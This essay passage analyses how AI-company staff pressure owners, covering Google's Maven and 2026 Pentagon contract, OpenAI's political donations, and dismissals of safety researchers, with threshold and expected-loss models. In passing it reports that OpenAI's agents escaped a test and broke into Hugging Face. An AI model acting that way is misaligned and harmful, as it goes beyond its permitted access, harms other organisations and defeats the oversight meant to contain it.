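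Neither organisers nor owners can see thresholds, so both will find a walkout hard to predict. In the original group of 100, an owner who did know them could prevent a walkout by winning over only the person with a threshold of 1, perhaps with a bonus. Organisers could repair the chain just as easily by finding one more person who would act early. But colleagues have to know who has acted, and an owner who controls the internal mailing lists can make that difficult.

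### People who are hard to replace

In Granovetter's model, researchers deciding whether to act mostly care how many others have acted, but an owner also cares who they are. The owner should give in when it expects departures to do more damage than the concession would. To estimate the damage from departures, it can multiply each person's chance of leaving by the loss their departure would cause, then add up the results.

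Suppose the owner loses 1 unit of value when an ordinary engineer leaves and 300 units when a senior scientist leaves. The table shows how many people must threaten to leave before the owner's expected loss from departures equals its loss from making a concession.

| Who threatens to leave | Chance that each one leaves | Concession costs 5 | Concession costs 100 | Concession costs 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
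| Engineers who have signed a letter | 2% | 250 | 5,000 | 9,000 |
| Engineers who are ready to resign | 50% | 10 | 200 | 360 |
| Senior scientists | 25% | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These numbers are invented and leave out the extra damage of losing a whole team at once, but they show why a pivotal employee can matter more than thousands of signatures. In this example, two scientists who may well stay pose as great a threat as 5,000 people who will almost certainly stay.

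A campaign that depends on two people needs little organising, but it fails if one of them declines. Senior scientists also have reasons to stay, such as large shareholdings and projects they have run for years. Recruiting them can still help a larger staff campaign, since a famous scientist's resignation may persuade people who would never have followed a stranger.

### What a signature tells the owner

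The economist Michael Spence argued in the 1970s that a signal is informative only if it is harder to send for people who are bluffing. A signed letter hardly meets this condition, because people who would never resign can sign it as easily as people who would.

Suppose 10 percent of a company's staff would resign over a contract. All of them sign a letter against it, and so do half of the others. Of every 100 employees, 55 have signed but only 10 would leave, so the chance that a signer would leave is about 18 percent, compared with 10 percent for the staff as a whole. If the organisers instead collect resignation letters that take effect on the day the company signs the contract, perhaps only 2 percent of the employees unwilling to resign will take part. The chance that a participant would leave is then about 85 percent.

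OpenAI employees also risked little by signing their letter of November 2023, but the board had to take their threat to quit seriously because Microsoft had offered them jobs, so they could leave without losing much.

Even so, a letter can help a campaign. It shows hesitant colleagues how many others agree with them, and it gives journalists a number to print. Signing can be risky when a company is cutting jobs, which makes each signature stronger evidence of commitment.

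### Project Maven, 2018

Early in 2018, Google employees learned that their company was working on Project Maven, which analysed drone footage as part of the American military's process for choosing targets. They wrote to Sundar Pichai, asking him to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build technology for war. About 4,000 of roughly 85,000 employees signed the letter, and around a dozen resigned. On 1 June Diane Greene, who then ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019.

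This was a win for the protesters, although the AI Principles that Google published the same month did not ban all military work. Google let the contract run out rather than cancelling it, and the data company Palantir later took over work on Maven, so the military still got its software.

The concession cost Google little revenue. Greene told staff that the contract was worth $9 million, while Google's parent company had taken in about $111 billion the year before. Leaked emails showed that Google's sales team hoped for much larger sales, but in 2018 it had not secured them. Engineers were scarce, and Google recruited them partly on its reputation for trying to do good.

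Google also changed after the Maven protest. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, Nolan (2026) interviewed Laura Nolan, an engineer who shares the reporter's surname and had resigned over Maven. She said Google responded to the protest by cracking down on internal communication, closing many mailing lists and its internal social network. In Granovetter's terms, this made it harder for employees to see how many others were ready to act. Her resignation means she isn't a neutral witness, but a DeepMind researcher separately told the reporter that many colleagues had not heard of the 2026 contract.

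### Turner's plan for Google, 2026

Most of what outsiders know about the 2026 campaign comes from Alex Turner, the DeepMind safety researcher who organised much of it. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, he says he began in January, after Department of Homeland Security officers had killed at least two people. He wanted Google to stop selling cloud services to the agencies involved. Within weeks the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to allow "all lawful use" of their models, and he shifted to trying to stop Google from agreeing.

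Turner judged that Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit. He considered recruiting ten people who were hard to replace, then decided that Jeff Dean alone might be enough. Dean was then Google's chief scientist and a leader of its Gemini models. He had been one of the company's first 30 employees, had publicly criticised the immigration agencies, and in 2018 had signed a pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner reasoned that a larger group would be easier to break up, because Pichai could offer a few members retention bonuses and the rest would lose confidence in each other.

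He wrote to Dean in February and asked how he could help. Dean suggested that he email Pichai, Hassabis and the head of Google Cloud, none of whom replied. Dean agreed to have lunch with him in March.

Meanwhile, Turner tried to make Dean feel that colleagues would support him. He posted a warning about the Pentagon's demands in a DeepMind discussion channel, then wrote privately to the more than 125 people who reacted with a heart. About 250 people at DeepMind and in Google's research division signed a petition to Dean within a day or two. Turner says several senior employees signalled that they would take a stand if Dean did. In Granovetter's terms, they had a threshold of 1, and Turner was trying to persuade Dean to go first.

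Turner also looked for help outside the company. According to Turner, Stuart Russell, an AI researcher and prominent opponent of autonomous weapons, agreed at a conference to seek a statement from the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI and promised a poll of its members, but neither happened.

In March Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic, which was suing the Pentagon after refusing its terms. Eighteen people from DeepMind also signed, eight of them at Turner's request. Their signatures probably had some effect. The New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials already hesitated to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven, and that the brief added to their worry that it might back out again. The protesters of 2018 had made Google a less attractive supplier even eight years later, but they had also given its managers a reason to show the Pentagon that staff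 could no longer make them back out.

### A proposal with one root of trust

Turner thought Dean would need something specific to ask Pichai for, since a vague request would probably get vague promises. He took holiday to write a 25-page proposal, and experts in military and surveillance law commented on it. It would have banned AI that chooses targets without human control and AI that profiles people who are not under suspicion, but allowed uses such as missile defence.

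Under the proposal, Google's chief scientist would appoint a review body to advise on contracts. Google Cloud, the division with the most to sell, would hold two of the body's seven seats. Members would step aside only from their own deals, and the body could delay a contract by no more than ten days. Pichai could overrule it, but a yearly report to all of Google's AI staff would disclose that he had. To dissolve the body, Google would have to give notice and disclose any unfixed breaches the body had found.

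The proposal asked for much less than DeepMind's 3-3-3 board, because Google could still have signed any deal it wanted. It was mainly meant to prevent Google from quietly abandoning commitments, as happened with DeepMind's bar on military use. Turner also included a few demands he was willing to drop, such as the review body's right to appeal to Alphabet's board.

The structure's weak point was its dependence on the chief scientist. Turner called that post the single root of trust, meaning the rest worked only if whoever held it was reasonable. Dean left Google less than five months after their lunch, and Google would have chosen his successor.

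Dean did not take up the suggestion that he lead the review body. Turner has kept the rest of their conversation private. On 1 April he sent the proposal directly to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They referred him to their subordinates, who seemed enthusiastic but warned that an answer would take months. The two senior staff never sent him an assessment.

During these weeks senior managers kept telling Turner that Google's leaders shared his concerns and would not accept "all lawful use". The Next Web quotes a similar account that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind, gave Bloomberg. She complained that the company mainly encouraged workers to trust its leaders to sign good contracts. If the managers were sincere, they misjudged their own company. Either way, their reassurances used up time while the contract moved forward.

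### Google signs

AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reports that on Monday 27 April more than 600 employees sent Pichai a letter urging him to reject any classified military work. Google signed a deal for such work at four o'clock that afternoon, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The two sides had presumably settled the terms by then, so Google would have had to break off a finished deal to satisfy the letter. Turner learned of the contract from a group chat shortly before midnight.

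Google had agreed after all to let the Pentagon use its AI for any lawful purpose. Experts told Nolan that the contract's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons don't bind the Pentagon, because they only describe uses for which Google's AI "is not intended". Google also can't veto particular uses. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, said that if a safety filter blocks something lawful that the government wants to do, Google must remove the filter.

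Google has defended the contract but has not answered Turner's account of how it handled his proposal. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had amended an existing contract and would provide access through an API, a software interface for sending requests to a model. Google told staff in an internal memo that it "proudly" works with the military. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny*, Google later told the BBC that it reviews public-sector contracts against its usage policies and AI principles, and that employees have channels for raising concerns.

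Turner thinks the mention of an API is misleading because people may imagine that requests go to Google's own computers, where someone could notice abuse. He expects a classified network would run Gemini on isolated servers that Google can't see. His guess is plausible, since Google had announced in 2025 that military customers could use Gemini at secret and top secret levels, and that one of its authorised systems was cut off from other networks.

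A better argument for the contract than the one about the API is that an elected government, answerable to courts and voters, arguably has a stronger claim than a company to decide what its armed forces may do. Google's refusal would also have achieved less than it might seem, because OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms. Opponents reply that the law has not caught up with AI. Legal experts told Nolan that American agencies can lawfully buy personal data from brokers and have AI analyse it, which in practice could amount to mass surveillance. The word "lawful" is therefore a weak limit on surveillance, which was what worried the staff.

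### Who left, and when

Turner left on 9 June without another job. René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android phone security, also resigned over the military contracts that month. The headline of Collins (2026), *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, comes from his criticism. Dean left in August, but has not publicly linked his departure to the contract. Two more DeepMind researchers, Liguori and Andreas Kirsch, left in October. Liguori had been on leave since Google signed. Kirsch had told Business Insider in April that he was "incredibly ashamed" (IBTimes UK, *'Incredibly Ashamed'*). The BBC reported that other staff had left or were preparing to leave, but gave no total.

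All these people left after the decision, too late to affect it. Their departures may still affect the next one, because Google now knows that some objectors are willing to quit. But only a handful of people are publicly known to have resigned over the contract, compared with more than 600 who signed, so a manager who guessed in April that most signers would stay was apparently right.

This doesn't show whether Turner was wrong to bet on a single pivotal scientist, because Dean may never have threatened to leave. Turner infers that he didn't, because he would expect such a threat to have won at least some binding limits in the contract. That inference is shaky, since Dean could have threatened to leave, lost the argument and stayed. Turner himself accepts that the Pentagon would have refused the terms in his proposal, so Google could have insisted on them only by turning down the contract.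 But Bullock thought OpenAI's contract seemed to include a real guarantee against some kinds of domestic surveillance, so the Pentagon may have been willing to give Google one as well.

Dean's later exit gives some indication of how pivotal he was. Turner writes that Pichai tried to keep him, so Google clearly didn't want to lose him. But Google's stake in his new company must have softened the loss. An owner that can turn a departing scientist into a partner has less to fear from a resignation than Turner assumed. Google might have found it harder to make Dean a partner if he had left in protest.

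### OpenAI's president and his donations

The campaign at OpenAI concerned Leading the Future, a super PAC formed in 2025 to support candidates friendly to the AI industry. A super PAC is an American political group that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. Leading the Future said that Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, would give it $50 million in two equal parts.

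Leading the Future's most prominent target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state law that imposes safety and reporting duties on the largest AI developers. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million against Bores in a congressional primary, and that he narrowly lost even though groups that favour AI safeguards spent more than $19 million supporting him.

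Brockman said he had given the money in a personal capacity, but many employees saw the donations as an attempt by OpenAI's leadership to block regulation. They also disliked some of the company's own lobbying. At a tense meeting in May, staff pressed Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, to explain how OpenAI was connected to the group, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*.

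Lovely reports that on 1 June Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, showed employees a blog post before the company published it. The post said that no outside political group spoke for OpenAI. One researcher was pleased that staff could now show it to people who worked in Congress. Transformer was less impressed because the post left out that Lehane had advised on creating Leading the Future. The head of a linked group had also named OpenAI as one of his four funders, but OpenAI and Leading the Future denied this.

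Ten days later Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt terrible the group had become "so much of a distraction for people here". He said he had given $25 million and had "no plans to donate more at this time". Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, notes that he never announced this publicly. It became news only at the end of September, when the New York Times obtained the message.

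Seven employees also funded the other side. By July they had given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that supports candidates who want stricter safety rules. One research engineer, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, gave $200,000 of this. Guardrails had raised about $742,000 by the end of June, while Leading the Future's main fund had raised nearly $76 million. The employees could not match that, but reporters noticed that people who studied AI's risks for OpenAI were funding a campaign against the company's president.

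OpenAI's position on state laws changed over the same months. It had supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. In the weeks after employees objected, it withdrew its support and endorsed SB 315, a much stronger bill that requires more transparency and later passed. It then backed the California auditing bill. Transformer reports that OpenAI also suggested SB 315, together with the RAISE Act and an earlier California law, as a model for federal rules.

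### Did OpenAI's staff cause the change?

Brockman told staff in June that he had no plans to give more to the super PAC, and that date rules out some explanations for his decision. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) describes a public backlash that had made the group almost toxic to candidates. But OpenAI didn't admit until July that its AI agents had broken out of a test and hacked another company, and about 100 Democratic campaign workers wrote their open letter against the group in September. Reports of his employees' donations to Guardrails also came after June, so that publicity can't have persuaded him, though it may have made it harder for him to change his mind.

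There was already outside pressure before June. Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026) reports that the boycott group QuitGPT claimed 700,000 pledges to cancel ChatGPT by mid-June. A company that sells subscriptions can't ignore a boycott, though the figure is the campaigners' own, and they were partly objecting to a separate $25 million donation to a group supporting President Trump.

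The second gift was already late by the time of the May meeting, which complicates the staff's version. Leading the Future had said in February that it would arrive by the end of March. Brockman may have had doubts before employees confronted Lehane. In a May interview, he said he disagreed with some of the group's spending. Staff may also have complained earlier in private, which would fit the delay equally well.

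The best evidence for staff influence is Brockman's explanation, which mentioned the harm to the company's image and the distraction for its people. He was writing to those people and had a reason to flatter them. But he chose to reassure them when he could have sent the money quietly and waited for the filings to reveal it. Staff pressure probably mattered a good deal here, alongside the embarrassment of being attached to an unpopular group.

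The case is weaker for the state bills. Sources close to the AI companies told Curi that executives had come to see some regulation as inevitable and wanted to shape it. Leading the Future endorsed the RAISE Act after spending millions against the man who co-wrote it. Its leaders did not have to keep AI researchers happy, so they were probably responding to politics, or perhaps following OpenAI.

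One source close to the Trump administration complained to Curi that the researchers had "neutered" the company. The source opposed the campaign and so had no obvious reason to exaggerate its success, except to embarrass OpenAI's executives. The researchers seem to have sped up a policy change that executives had other reasons to make.

### Why Google's staff failed in 2026

| | Project Maven, 2018 | Google's Pentagon contract, 2026 | OpenAI's politics, 2026 |
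|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Cancel a small contract and never build technology for war | Refuse classified work, or at least accept binding limits | Keep away from Leading the Future and support stronger laws |
| Numbers | About 4,000 signatures and a dozen resignations | About 250 signatures, then more than 600, and a few resignations | A staff meeting, public criticism and seven known donors |
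| Leverage | Scarce engineers and bad publicity | Dean's possible departure | Scarce researchers and bad publicity |
| Timing | A year before the contract expired | The largest letter came on the day Google signed | While Brockman's second gift was overdue |
| Result | Google did not renew | Google signed without binding limits | Brockman dropped the gift, and OpenAI backed two state bills |

These cases differ most in how much the company had to give up. Maven was worth very little to Google at the time. Brockman would have paid for his gift himself, so dropping it cost OpenAI nothing and spared it some embarrassment. The 2026 contract opened a much larger market. The Next Web reports that the Pentagon's 2026 budget included $13.4 billion for AI and autonomous systems, and that the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for a single autonomous warfare group the following year.

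Cost can't be the whole explanation, because Google also gave up its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon contract in October 2018. It might not have won anyway, but its managers were evidently more willing to disappoint the Pentagon then than eight years later.

Credible threats to quit explain only some of these outcomes. They fit what happened at Google, where about a dozen people left over Maven before the company gave in, and hardly anyone left before it signed in 2026. But OpenAI made a concession over Brockman's donations even though nobody there is known to have threatened to resign. An owner may grant a concession that gives up almost nothing simply to end an argument. OpenAI's executives also vividly remembered what their staff could do if provoked.

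Changes in the labour market should have helped Turner's plan and hurt the open letter. Laura Nolan said that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened tech workers, and that companies thought AI might replace engineers. Meanwhile, a small number of elite researchers had become more valuable than ever. Ordinary employees therefore had less leverage than in 2018, and fewer of them signed the letter. Alphabet had grown to roughly 190,000 employees, so 600 signatures represented about 0.3 percent of its workforce. Turner was probably right to look for people who were hard to replace, but he had only one candidate, who had not made a commitment.

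The risk of government punishment had also grown. In 2018 Google could leave Maven without much fear of it, but in 2026 the Pentagon had just labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk for refusing its terms, and Google had large government contracts to protect. Refusing would have meant losing the new work and perhaps being penalized as well. In the earlier table, adding a penalty of 80 to the loss of a contract worth 100 raises the number of senior scientists who must be ready to resign from two to three, and the number of engineers from 200 to 360.

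OpenAI's Pentagon contract helps show how much this pressure explains, because OpenAI dealt with the same Pentagon in the same months and also agreed to "all lawful use". In response, some staff dissented, customers boycotted the company and at least one senior employee resigned. Altman apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and promised to renegotiate parts of it. OpenAI has published only some of the contract, and other clauses may undermine its guarantees, but Bullock and another expert judged it stronger than Google's on the available evidence.

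Government pressure can explain why Google signed a contract, but it less easily explains why the limits were so weak. Public attention may account for some of the difference between Google and OpenAI. ChatGPT users could cancel their subscriptions, and journalists examined every clause that OpenAI released. Google signed later, announced nothing to its staff, and could point to several companies that had already accepted similar terms. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan thought Google was hoping that people had moved on.

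Some DeepMind employees want to unionise to rebuild their leverage. One told Fortune that a union might win them a place in ethics reviews, or even on Alphabet's board. A union could also help with Granovetter's problem, because members learn from a strike ballot how many others will act, before anyone has to go first. It would help less with the few scientists Google most fears losing, who can negotiate for themselves and may see no reason to join.

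## Pay, secrecy terms and dismissal: how companies answer dissent

The staff campaigns at Google and OpenAI depended on people willing to speak before they knew how many colleagues would join them. An owner can discourage such people without conceding anything, because it controls their pay, the secrecy terms in their contracts and whether they keep their jobs.

### One employee's choice

Suppose a safety researcher is deciding whether to criticise a planned release. Let B be what she expects speaking out to be worth to her, p the chance that the company dismisses her for it, and L what dismissal would cost her. She speaks if

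B > p × L.

At AI companies L can be very large, because much of the pay comes as shares that vest, which means employees gain ownership of them in stages over several years. Someone who leaves usually loses any unvested shares. If the researcher has $4 million of unvested shares and puts the chance of dismissal at 20 percent, her expected loss is 0.2 × $4 million, or $800,000.

B is harder to put in dollars. Suppose she would give up $5 million to stop the release, and thinks that speaking out would make the company 10 percentage points more likely to stop it. Then B is $500,000, which is less than her expected loss, so she stays silent. A colleague with the same views but only $1 million of unvested shares would have an expected loss of $200,000 and would speak out. Large share packages therefore discourage some of the people whose criticism would have the most influence, unless the company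 needs them so much that they can assume it won't dismiss them.

### How one dismissal changes everyone's estimate

Employees can't look up p, so they have to infer it from what happened to earlier critics. Suppose the researcher's 20 percent estimate averages two possibilities: a one-third chance that her company is punitive and dismisses half of its critics, and a two-thirds chance that it is tolerant and dismisses only 5 percent.

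Now the company dismisses a critic without giving a reason. By Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, the chance that the company is punitive rises to (1/3 × 0.5) ÷ 0.2, or about 83 percent. Her estimate of her own risk rises to 42.5 percent and her expected loss to $1.7 million, although nobody has threatened her.

A critic who speaks out and keeps their job has the opposite, much smaller effect, lowering her estimate from 20 percent to about 14. In this example, it would take four such critics to offset one unexplained dismissal.

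A company can prevent the damage by showing that it would have dismissed anyone for the same conduct. Staff then learn nothing about how it treats critics, and the estimate stays at 20 percent. If colleagues hear both sides and think dissent and misconduct are equally likely causes, the estimate settles halfway, at about 31 percent.

Unclear rules also endanger people who have criticised nobody. Suppose a researcher sends 50 messages a year to outside evaluators as part of her job, and there is a 0.5 percent chance that the company will later call any given message a breach of confidentiality. The chance that the company calls at least one message a breach in a year is 1 − 0.995^50, or about 22 percent. Her ordinary work is now as risky as public criticism was before. If nearly everyone breaks a vague rule now and then, managers can choose whom to punish.

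### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until 2024 OpenAI could also threaten to take away shares that employees already owned. In May of that year Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and to keep that promise secret. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose their vested shares.

Vesting normally gives a company leverage over employees only until they leave, but these agreements extended that leverage for life. Their secrecy made them more effective, because outsiders could not tell whether former employees were content or had signed away the right to complain.

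Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI governance researcher, left in April 2024 and refused to sign, though he expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. He later told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on AGI's risks. He said the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what it considered appropriate to publish.

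Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, that he had not known about the clause, and that it embarrassed him. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested shares, though he may have signed them without reading every clause. About a week after the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, and it released most of them from the promise not to criticise the company.

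Altman's defence that OpenAI never used the clause is weaker than it sounds, because the clause could keep people quiet without being used. Exposure worked quickly because OpenAI gained little from the terms once they were public and would have had trouble defending them to the researchers it wanted to hire.

In an open letter that June, several former employees accused AI companies of having retaliated against people who spoke out, according to The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law mostly protects people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal.

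### Coxon leaves Anthropic

Two years later, researchers were speaking much more freely. According to Curi, the most sought-after researchers now had favourable vesting schedules, and their employers largely let them post what they liked.

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and he said that neither company was acting responsibly. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) put the total views of Coxon's seven posts at 169 million, 28 times as many as Leike's resignation from OpenAI had received.

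Coxon left two months before his stock options would have vested, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. By resigning he was certain to lose the options, whereas speaking out while employed would only have put them at risk. This made it hard to argue that he was looking for money.

His colleagues took a different risk by agreeing with him publicly and staying. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Others called the criticism "broadly accurate". Dario Amodei then said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". After that, Anthropic could hardly have punished anyone for saying the same, so its staff had good reason to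 lower their estimate of p.

But Amodei also published a plan to keep building. An owner can tolerate a lot of criticism that doesn't change its decisions, and may even gain a reputation for openness. The freedom to speak is valuable to safety advocates, but granting it doesn't require the owner to accept more oversight.

Altman took a more substantial step on 12 September, when he promised to match an Anthropic pledge to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. The uproar over Coxon may have helped, but it is hard to say how much, because both companies were also under pressure over AI agents that had escaped from tests.

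### Three dismissals at OpenAI

That same week, Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so. His colleague Mikita Balesni wrote that AI was more than 10 percent likely to kill all humans. By 1 October OpenAI had dismissed both of them and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on its safety team, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026).

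Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of a July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had asked METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, to examine the incident, and Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR. In September a letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited a newspaper report that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the audit and given the auditors data covering only one week.

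OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It also alleged a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). After the three published their side, the company replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

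The three had set out their account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, including its Safety and Security Committee. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny that they acted outside their jobs:

- Korbak says managers told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. The letter says the company was still developing its policies for the investigation while he was working on it.
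- Balesni was coordinating with other companies on keeping models monitorable, which means that people can follow a model's reasoning well enough to catch misbehaviour. He says that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents, and that he kept his managers informed.
- Wang says the reason she heard was that she had accessed an executive's email. OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting, and the IT department had not removed it when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by accident and says she told the executive within minutes.

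They also deny leaking to The Information, which had published an article in September about how hard it is to monitor OpenAI's newest models. Wang warned former colleagues that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". She is not neutral, but her warning follows the same inference as the example with Bayes' rule. Staff may become more careful even if they aren't sure she is right.

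The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext to stop working with METR, but it did not. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names METR among four outside groups whose staff will work inside the company, though critics say the access falls short of Altman's promise. The protocols include a section on discussions with employees, the subject on which the three had asked for clear rules, but it came too late to guide Korbak.

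### Retaliation or a breach of trust

OpenAI has good reasons to keep secrets. Safety staff know about weaknesses in unreleased models and in the company's defences that a thief or hostile government could use. An investigation of a break-in also involves information that belongs to the victim. If executives think their documents will leak, they will probably share fewer of them, and safety staff, who need information from across the company, may be the first to lose access. A company may also be unable to publish its evidence for a dismissal without exposing the same secrets or inviting a lawsuit from the person it dismissed. Lawyers would probably advise silence whether or not the dismissals were justified, so OpenAI's silence is weak evidence against it.

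Another fact makes simple retaliation for public criticism less likely. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition on pacing AI development, and the company did not dismiss hundreds of people. But a company that wanted to frighten its critics would need to dismiss only a few, and these three had unusually close contact with outsiders. The timing of the dismissals is weak evidence, because all three had been posting about safety for weeks and almost any dismissal would have come soon after a post.

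Only OpenAI has most of the better evidence. The company says the three broke "clear policies", while the letter describes policies that were still changing. OpenAI could show the relevant policy and the date it took effect without revealing any confidential messages. It would be even more useful to know whether employees who were not known as critics had sent similar material outside the company, or opened the wrong email, and kept their jobs. If so, that would point strongly towards retaliation.

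OpenAI's case would also be stronger if the investigation began with a routine security alert in August than if it began with an executive's complaint about someone's posts. An independent reviewer could read the messages in confidence and judge whether they contained anything METR was not supposed to know. The reviewer could also ask why nobody gave the three a chance to respond to a rumour that they had shared a memo written for the board. Failing to ask them doesn't prove bad faith, but it makes a mistake more likely.

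The public evidence doesn't establish that OpenAI retaliated. But the narrower complaint that the remaining staff can't tell which conduct led to the dismissals is well founded. Wang's case looks the easiest to resolve, because the company's computer records should show when she asked for her access to be removed and how quickly she reported the email.

Earlier cases at OpenAI ended in similar disputes. In April 2024 the company dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety, and Pavel Izmailov, who had spent time on the safety team, for alleged leaking. In *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, Woo and Palazzolo could not establish what the two researchers had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner later said he had sent outside researchers a planning document on safety after removing the sensitive parts, and that his earlier memo to the board about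 poor security had annoyed executives. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal.

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive who had opposed plans for erotica in ChatGPT. The company said that she had discriminated against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false", according to the radio station KFGO. A company with thousands of employees will have sound reasons to dismiss some safety staff over two and a half years, and each of these decisions may have been justified. But colleagues who can't check the reasons will still raise their estimate of p each time.

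### What would make speaking out less costly

Faster vesting reduces what a critic can lose. If half of the researcher's $4 million had already vested when the company dismissed her colleague, her expected loss would be $850,000 instead of $1.7 million. Companies use slow vesting to keep people, so they will be reluctant to give it up, but competition for researchers has already forced some of them to offer better terms. Faster vesting also makes it easier to resign, which strengthens a threat to leave.

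A good legal claim also reduces the expected cost of dismissal. If the researcher had a 40 percent chance of winning back the value of her shares in court, she would expect dismissal to cost her $2.4 million instead of $4 million. But winning could take years of expensive legal work, just after she had lost her salary. A legal defence fund would let her pursue the claim, but it would achieve little if the law gave her no claim.

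| Situation | Chance of dismissal | Cost of dismissal | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | $4 million | $800,000 |
| After one unexplained dismissal | 42.5% | $4 million | $1.7 million |
| Same, with half the shares vested | 42.5% | $2 million | $850,000 |
| Same, with a 40% chance of recovery in court | 42.5% | $2.4 million | $1.02 million |
| Same, with both | 42.5% | $1.2 million | $510,000 |

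Written rules for contact with outside evaluators would reduce p, the chance that any one message causes a breach. They could specify which documents an employee may share, who approves exceptions and how quickly, and what happens after an honest mistake. If such rules cut p from 0.5 percent to 0.05 percent, someone who sends 50 messages a year would see their yearly risk of a breach fall from 22 percent to about 2.5 percent.

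*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI published for outside assessors on 22 September give the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Employees need equally clear rules for raising safety concerns. Owners would benefit too, because a company that dismisses someone under a clear rule can explain the decision without frightening other employees. Of the concessions safety advocates could ask for, this may be the easiest for owners to grant.

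### Whistleblower law

American employers can generally dismiss people for any reason the law does not forbid, so a critic's protection depends on what the exceptions cover. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the largest AI models, added an exception for AI safety. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would add a broader one. The European Union relies on its general Whistleblower Directive, which the EU's AI Act extends to breaches of that Act.

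| | California's SB 53 | Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees and independent contractors | Employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff, among others |
| What | A specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53's safety and transparency rules | Breaches of federal law involving AI, security lapses that could allow theft of the technology, and serious dangers that the company has failed to address | Breaches of the AI Act and of EU law in several other fields |
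| To whom | The state attorney general, federal authorities, superiors, and colleagues with power to investigate | Federal agencies, Congress, superiors, and colleagues with power to investigate | Internal channels and public authorities, or the public under certain conditions |
| Remedy | Court orders against retaliation, and legal fees | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal fees | Compensation and interim relief under national law, with the burden of proof on the employer |
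| Late 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Still a bill | Covers breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026 |

SB 53 partly addresses the complaint in the 2024 open letter by protecting some warnings about dangers that break no law. The threshold is high, though, because the danger must come from a catastrophic risk, which means, roughly, that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The law also makes it easier for employees to challenge a dismissal. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

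SB 53 would probably cover the three OpenAI employees, since their work involved serious risks from AI. But the law does not list METR or researchers at other companies among the people they may tell. If OpenAI dismissed Korbak for how he talked to METR, the law would give him little help, even though OpenAI had assigned him to talk to them. Coxon would probably have had no protection if he had stayed and posted the same criticism, because he trained models rather than assessing their risks and made his criticism publicly on social media.

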